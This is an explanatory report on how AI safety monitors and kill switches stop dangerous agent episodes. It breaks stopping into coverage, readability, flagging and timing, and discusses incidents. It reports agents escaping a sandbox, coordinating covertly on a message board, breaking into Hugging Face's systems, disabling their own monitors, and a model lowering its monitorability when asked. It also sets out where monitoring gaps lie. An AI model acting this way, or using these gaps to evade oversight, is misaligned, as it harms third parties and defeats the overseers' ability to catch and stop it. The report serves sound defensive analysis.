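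Neither test can rule out a model that reveals its reasoning during evaluations and conceals it afterwards. OpenAI checked whether Astra could manipulate its measured monitorability on coding tasks with no honest solution. When the prompt asked Astra to be less monitorable, the monitor caught fewer of its hacks. Astra couldn't make itself more monitorable than usual on request, but a model could still produce a misleading figure by behaving normally in the test and concealing its reasoning in use. Developers can make this harder by planting test cases in ordinary work, where the model is less likely to recognise them, and by checking recall against incidents they discovered without reading the trace.

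## The risk that remains after a stop is installed

A monitor with high recall can still fail to prevent harm, because it can't flag a session it never reads, and the agent may finish before anyone acts on a flag. A developer estimating how many dangerous episodes would still end in harm has to count these failures as well as the monitor's misses.

### Four things that have to go right

Four things have to happen for the mechanism to stop a dangerous episode. Each has a probability, which assumes that the ones before it have happened:

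- The monitor reads the episode (*c*, for coverage).
- The model writes its dangerous reasoning in a form the monitor can read (*d*).
- The monitor flags that reasoning (*q*).
- The stop takes effect before the harm (*t*).

The share of dangerous episodes that the mechanism stops is then

*c* × *d* × *q* × *t*.

Suppose *c* and *d* are each 95% and *q* and *t* are each 90%. The product is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.73, so about 27% of dangerous episodes go unstopped even though the monitor catches 90% of the dangerous reasoning it can read. The table shows what happens to 1,000 dangerous episodes at each step of the chain.

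| Step | Success rate | Episodes lost here | Episodes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads the episode | 95% | 50 | 950 |
| Model writes the reasoning readably | 95% | 48 | 902 |
| Monitor flags it | 90% | 90 | 812 |
| Stop comes in time | 90% | 81 | 731 |

The unstopped share of 27% is slightly pessimistic, because a monitor can sometimes flag an episode from the agent's actions when the trace reveals nothing. If it caught half of those episodes, the share would fall to 25%.

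The four figures also affect one another. If a slower monitor raised *q* from 90% to 95% but lowered *t* from 90% to 85%, the mechanism would stop slightly fewer episodes, despite the monitor's better recall.

### Which weakness to fix first

Perfect coverage would raise the share of episodes stopped from 73% to 77%, while either perfect flagging or perfect timing alone would raise it to 81%. If every improvement took the same effort, the developer should start with the factor that has the lowest rate, because the share of episodes stopped is the product of the factors and can't exceed the smallest one.

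Coverage is usually much easier to raise than recall, though. A developer can often raise coverage by switching on a monitor it already has, but nobody knows how to make a model write down reasoning it doesn't need to write. Raising coverage can therefore be the better choice even when the monitor's recall is lower than its coverage.

Fixing one weakness isn't enough when the harm could be catastrophic. If the chance of stopping an episode is the product of four equal factors, each would need to be about 99.75% to leave only 1% of episodes unstopped.

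The number of unstopped episodes also grows with use. On average, it equals the number of sessions times the base rate times the unstopped share. In the earlier example, 10 of 10 million sessions were dangerous, so an unstopped share of 27% gives 2.7 unstopped episodes. With 100 million sessions there would be 27, even if neither the model nor the monitor got worse. To keep the number at 2.7, the developer would have to cut the unstopped share to 2.7%, which requires every step to succeed about 99.3% of the time.

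### When the monitor isn't running

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much depends on coverage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which they had to break into software to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI ran the evaluation with reduced safeguards to find out what its models could do.

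By 8 July, the agents had found a way to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. They also used the server as a message board, although most were supposed to be working alone. Some agents that were stuck on their tasks began looking for answers on other companies' systems, and on 11 July they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

They were often frank about this in their traces. One agent wrote that the group was attacking a third party with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized". There was plenty for a topic rule or a plan rule to flag. OpenAI had trace monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. That made *c* zero, so the readability of the traces made no difference.

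OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July, after Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, when its cybersecurity monitoring picked up unusual use of credentials. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face said its own AI was integral to detecting the attack.

An average can hide a gap like this. Suppose a company monitors 99% of its sessions, but half of the dangerous episodes occur in the other 1%, because that is where it runs its riskiest tests with the fewest safeguards. The monitor then covers about 50% of dangerous episodes. This is the figure that belongs in the chain, and a developer can't get it by counting sessions.

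In OpenAI's later replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. This is good evidence that coverage was the main thing missing. It is weaker evidence about the next attack, because OpenAI ran the replay with hindsight and, as Diario TI points out, nobody has published an independent validation.

A replay also can't show whether anyone would have acted on the alert. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The leaders who handled a server outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. The evaluations then resumed, and the agents soon had a new board.

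OpenAI has since made trace monitoring mandatory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. For models in Astra's class, the rule also covers all other research use with tools.

### Claimed coverage and actual coverage

In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from unusual or local setups. According to Diario TI, METR and Redwood Research later found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The two figures cover different months, so the second doesn't prove the first wrong.

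This difference in coverage matters most when the other three steps are reliable. If those steps together succeed 99% of the time, reducing coverage from 99.9% to 90% raises the share of dangerous episodes left unstopped from 1.1% to 10.9%. In the weaker chain from the first example, the same reduction would raise that share only from 23% to 31%.

A monitor can also have high coverage and still be unable to stop anything. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the March system reviewed sessions after they had ended. It could help OpenAI discover a pattern of bad behavior or limit later damage, but it could not stop harm done within a session, so *t* was zero for that harm.

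Agents can themselves reduce how much of their work is monitored. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents disabled or weakened monitoring during internal coding jobs. A developer should keep the monitor and its settings where the agent has no permission to change them. The developer should also compare the monitor's records with a separate count of everything the model produced, because the monitor's own log won't include sessions that never reached it.

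Coverage of outside customers is harder to determine. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, monitoring and automatic stopping depend on the type of request and how it preserves the conversation's context. Diario TI adds that OpenAI's promises not to retain some customers' data can limit the information available to the monitor. A monitor may then read every request and still lack the earlier part of a plan, which in the chain is closer to a failure of *q* than of *c*.

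### The two and a half hours in September

In September 2026, a model reached an outside chatbot during training. The monitor flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a review began three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and according to NDTV, staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

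About nine-tenths of the time between the escape and the shutdown passed after the alert. A monitor that raised the alert immediately would have saved 15 minutes.

Whether a delay like this matters depends on how soon the harm would occur. The table compares three response times, measured from the first sign of danger. The first is roughly the response time in September. The second allows 15 minutes for the flag, the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its responders to rule out a false alarm, and 35 seconds for the stop. The third assumes an instant flag and an automatic stop. The times to harm are invented, except the last, which is based on the replay.

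| Harm | Time to harm | Stopped after 2.5 hours? | After 46 minutes? | After 35 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database with one command | 1 second | No | No | No |
| Posting a password publicly | 5 minutes | No | No | Yes |
| Sending out a large set of weights | 2 hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking into another company's systems | 30 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the four harms were equally common, *t* would be 25%, 50% or 75%. A developer can't quote *t* for a switch without saying which harms the switch is meant to prevent.

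The agent's reasoning can also change faster than the monitor checks it. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A monitor that read the trace during the pause might reasonably have let the agent carry on. OpenAI plans to review its largest training runs at least every 30 minutes, but with a gap that long, the next review could easily have come after the agent had acted.

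### What Control Room fixes

OpenAI's Control Room, the switch introduced in November 2026, shortens the last part of the delay. The software that runs the models checks each job's identity number with Control Room before producing output. A job therefore stops within 35 seconds of the decision to end it, and every job stops if Control Room fails.

NDTV points out that the shutdown doesn't depend on the job's own code obeying an instruction. That should prevent a repeat of September's failed automatic stop, as long as the monitor or a responder orders the shutdown. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now also have an approved safety case. This gives OpenAI a chance to refuse a badly protected job before it starts.

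The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that, at launch, the rule of refusing all requests during a failure applied only to research on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside Control Room. Without those checks, a job could avoid the switch by never registering.

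### What Control Room doesn't fix

Control Room does nothing about an episode that the monitor never read or failed to flag, and it doesn't help a responder who can't tell whether an alert is real. In the first example, raising *t* from 90% to 100% would still leave 19% of dangerous episodes unstopped.

Refusing all requests when Control Room fails is sensible, but it doesn't help when a monitor fails and Control Room is still working. If the switch had existed in July and the monitors had still been off, the switch would have kept authorising the agents' requests until someone noticed the attack another way. A developer could prevent this by refusing output to any job whose monitor has stopped reporting, but every fault in the monitor would then halt some research.

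A dangerous episode can also involve more than one job. The agents in July pooled their work across separate evaluations, so if only the job that triggered the alert had been stopped, the others could still have used what it had found. Responders need a way to identify every job that has shared messages or credentials with the one that triggered the alert, and to stop them all together.

Stopping the model doesn't undo what it has already done either. In July, the agents gained a foothold in an application on Modal, another cloud platform, and collected credentials from Hugging Face's servers. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face described control software that moved itself between public services. Such software can keep running after the model that wrote it is stopped, and someone else can use stolen credentials that nobody has cancelled.

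Some products block an agent's access instead. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. The company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. Blocking credentials and stopping output would work well together, because each stops something the other leaves running.

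Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems. The company has other ways to take down the models that serve customers, which run on more centralised servers. None of these switches would work on a copy of the weights running on someone else's computers, so a stop that comes after the weights are stolen does little good.

### What a developer can claim

A developer can claim from the chain, at most, that the mechanism stops a certain share of dangerous episodes, for one kind of harm and one version of the system. For example, the developer might claim that it stops at least 95% of attempts to steal the weights during internal coding work, if real attempts resemble the tests. Thefts could still be common, because their number also depends on how often the model tries.

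Multiplying the results of separate tests is a poor way to support even this claim. If a developer tests each of the four steps on 300 independent cases and finds no failures, each step has a 95% lower confidence limit of about 99% on its success rate. But the product of the four limits is about 96%, and the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%. Separate tests may also miss interactions between the steps, such as when an attack is both hard to detect and quick to finish.

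A drill that tests the whole stopping process needs far fewer cases. The developer stages an attack with a harmless target, places it among ordinary jobs, and records whether the stop comes before the agent reaches the target. If 300 independent drills produce no failures, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the mechanism stops at least 99% of such attacks. The responders take part, so the result also reflects any confusion about who should end the run.

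The developer has to run these drills where danger is likely. If they all take place in well-monitored coding sessions, the results won't apply to a cyber evaluation that has no monitor. Separate tests are better than drills for finding the cause of a failure, so a developer needs both. If the developer has no credible figure for one of the four steps, such as how often the model writes down its plan, good figures for the other three don't support any claim about the whole process.

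### Harms that need another safeguard

For some harms, making dangerous episodes rarer reduces risk more than improving the stop does. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. If a similar reduction applied to the 10 dangerous sessions in the earlier example, the average number unstopped would fall from 2.7 to 0.027, whereas perfect flagging would reduce it only to 1.9. However, the 100-fold figure comes from one evaluation, and a developer that wants to measure a model's full abilities may have to remove those protections.

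Better tasks would also have helped. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task seems broken or impossible.

When a single command can cause the harm, a safeguard has to act before the command runs. OpenAI tells developers in its documentation to keep human approval for consequential actions, because its monitor runs alongside the agent and can miss things. Backups also help by making some losses recoverable. Approval is much less useful against a long plan made of harmless-looking steps, like the split access token, which is why OpenAI also monitors whole sessions.

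There is more time to stop the theft of a model's weights, but the loss could be so large that even a 1% chance of failing to stop it is too high. So the developer also needs strict limits on who can read the weights and on what can leave the network. The Insider reports that after the September incident, OpenAI kept its models off the internet when it resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI is also redesigning its networks so that compromising one job isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal systems.

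The benefit of a second safeguard depends on how often it fails in the episodes the stop misses. If isolation fails in 10% of them, the 27% in the first example falls to 2.7%. If a model capable of getting past the monitor can also escape the sandbox half the time, the figure is about 13%. The agents in July combined previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that OpenAI had tested, so a developer shouldn't assume the lower figure.

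A stop is least useful when the harm comes from something the agent fails to do. If an agent leaves a security hole out of its report, halting it won't add the missing finding, so someone else has to check the work.
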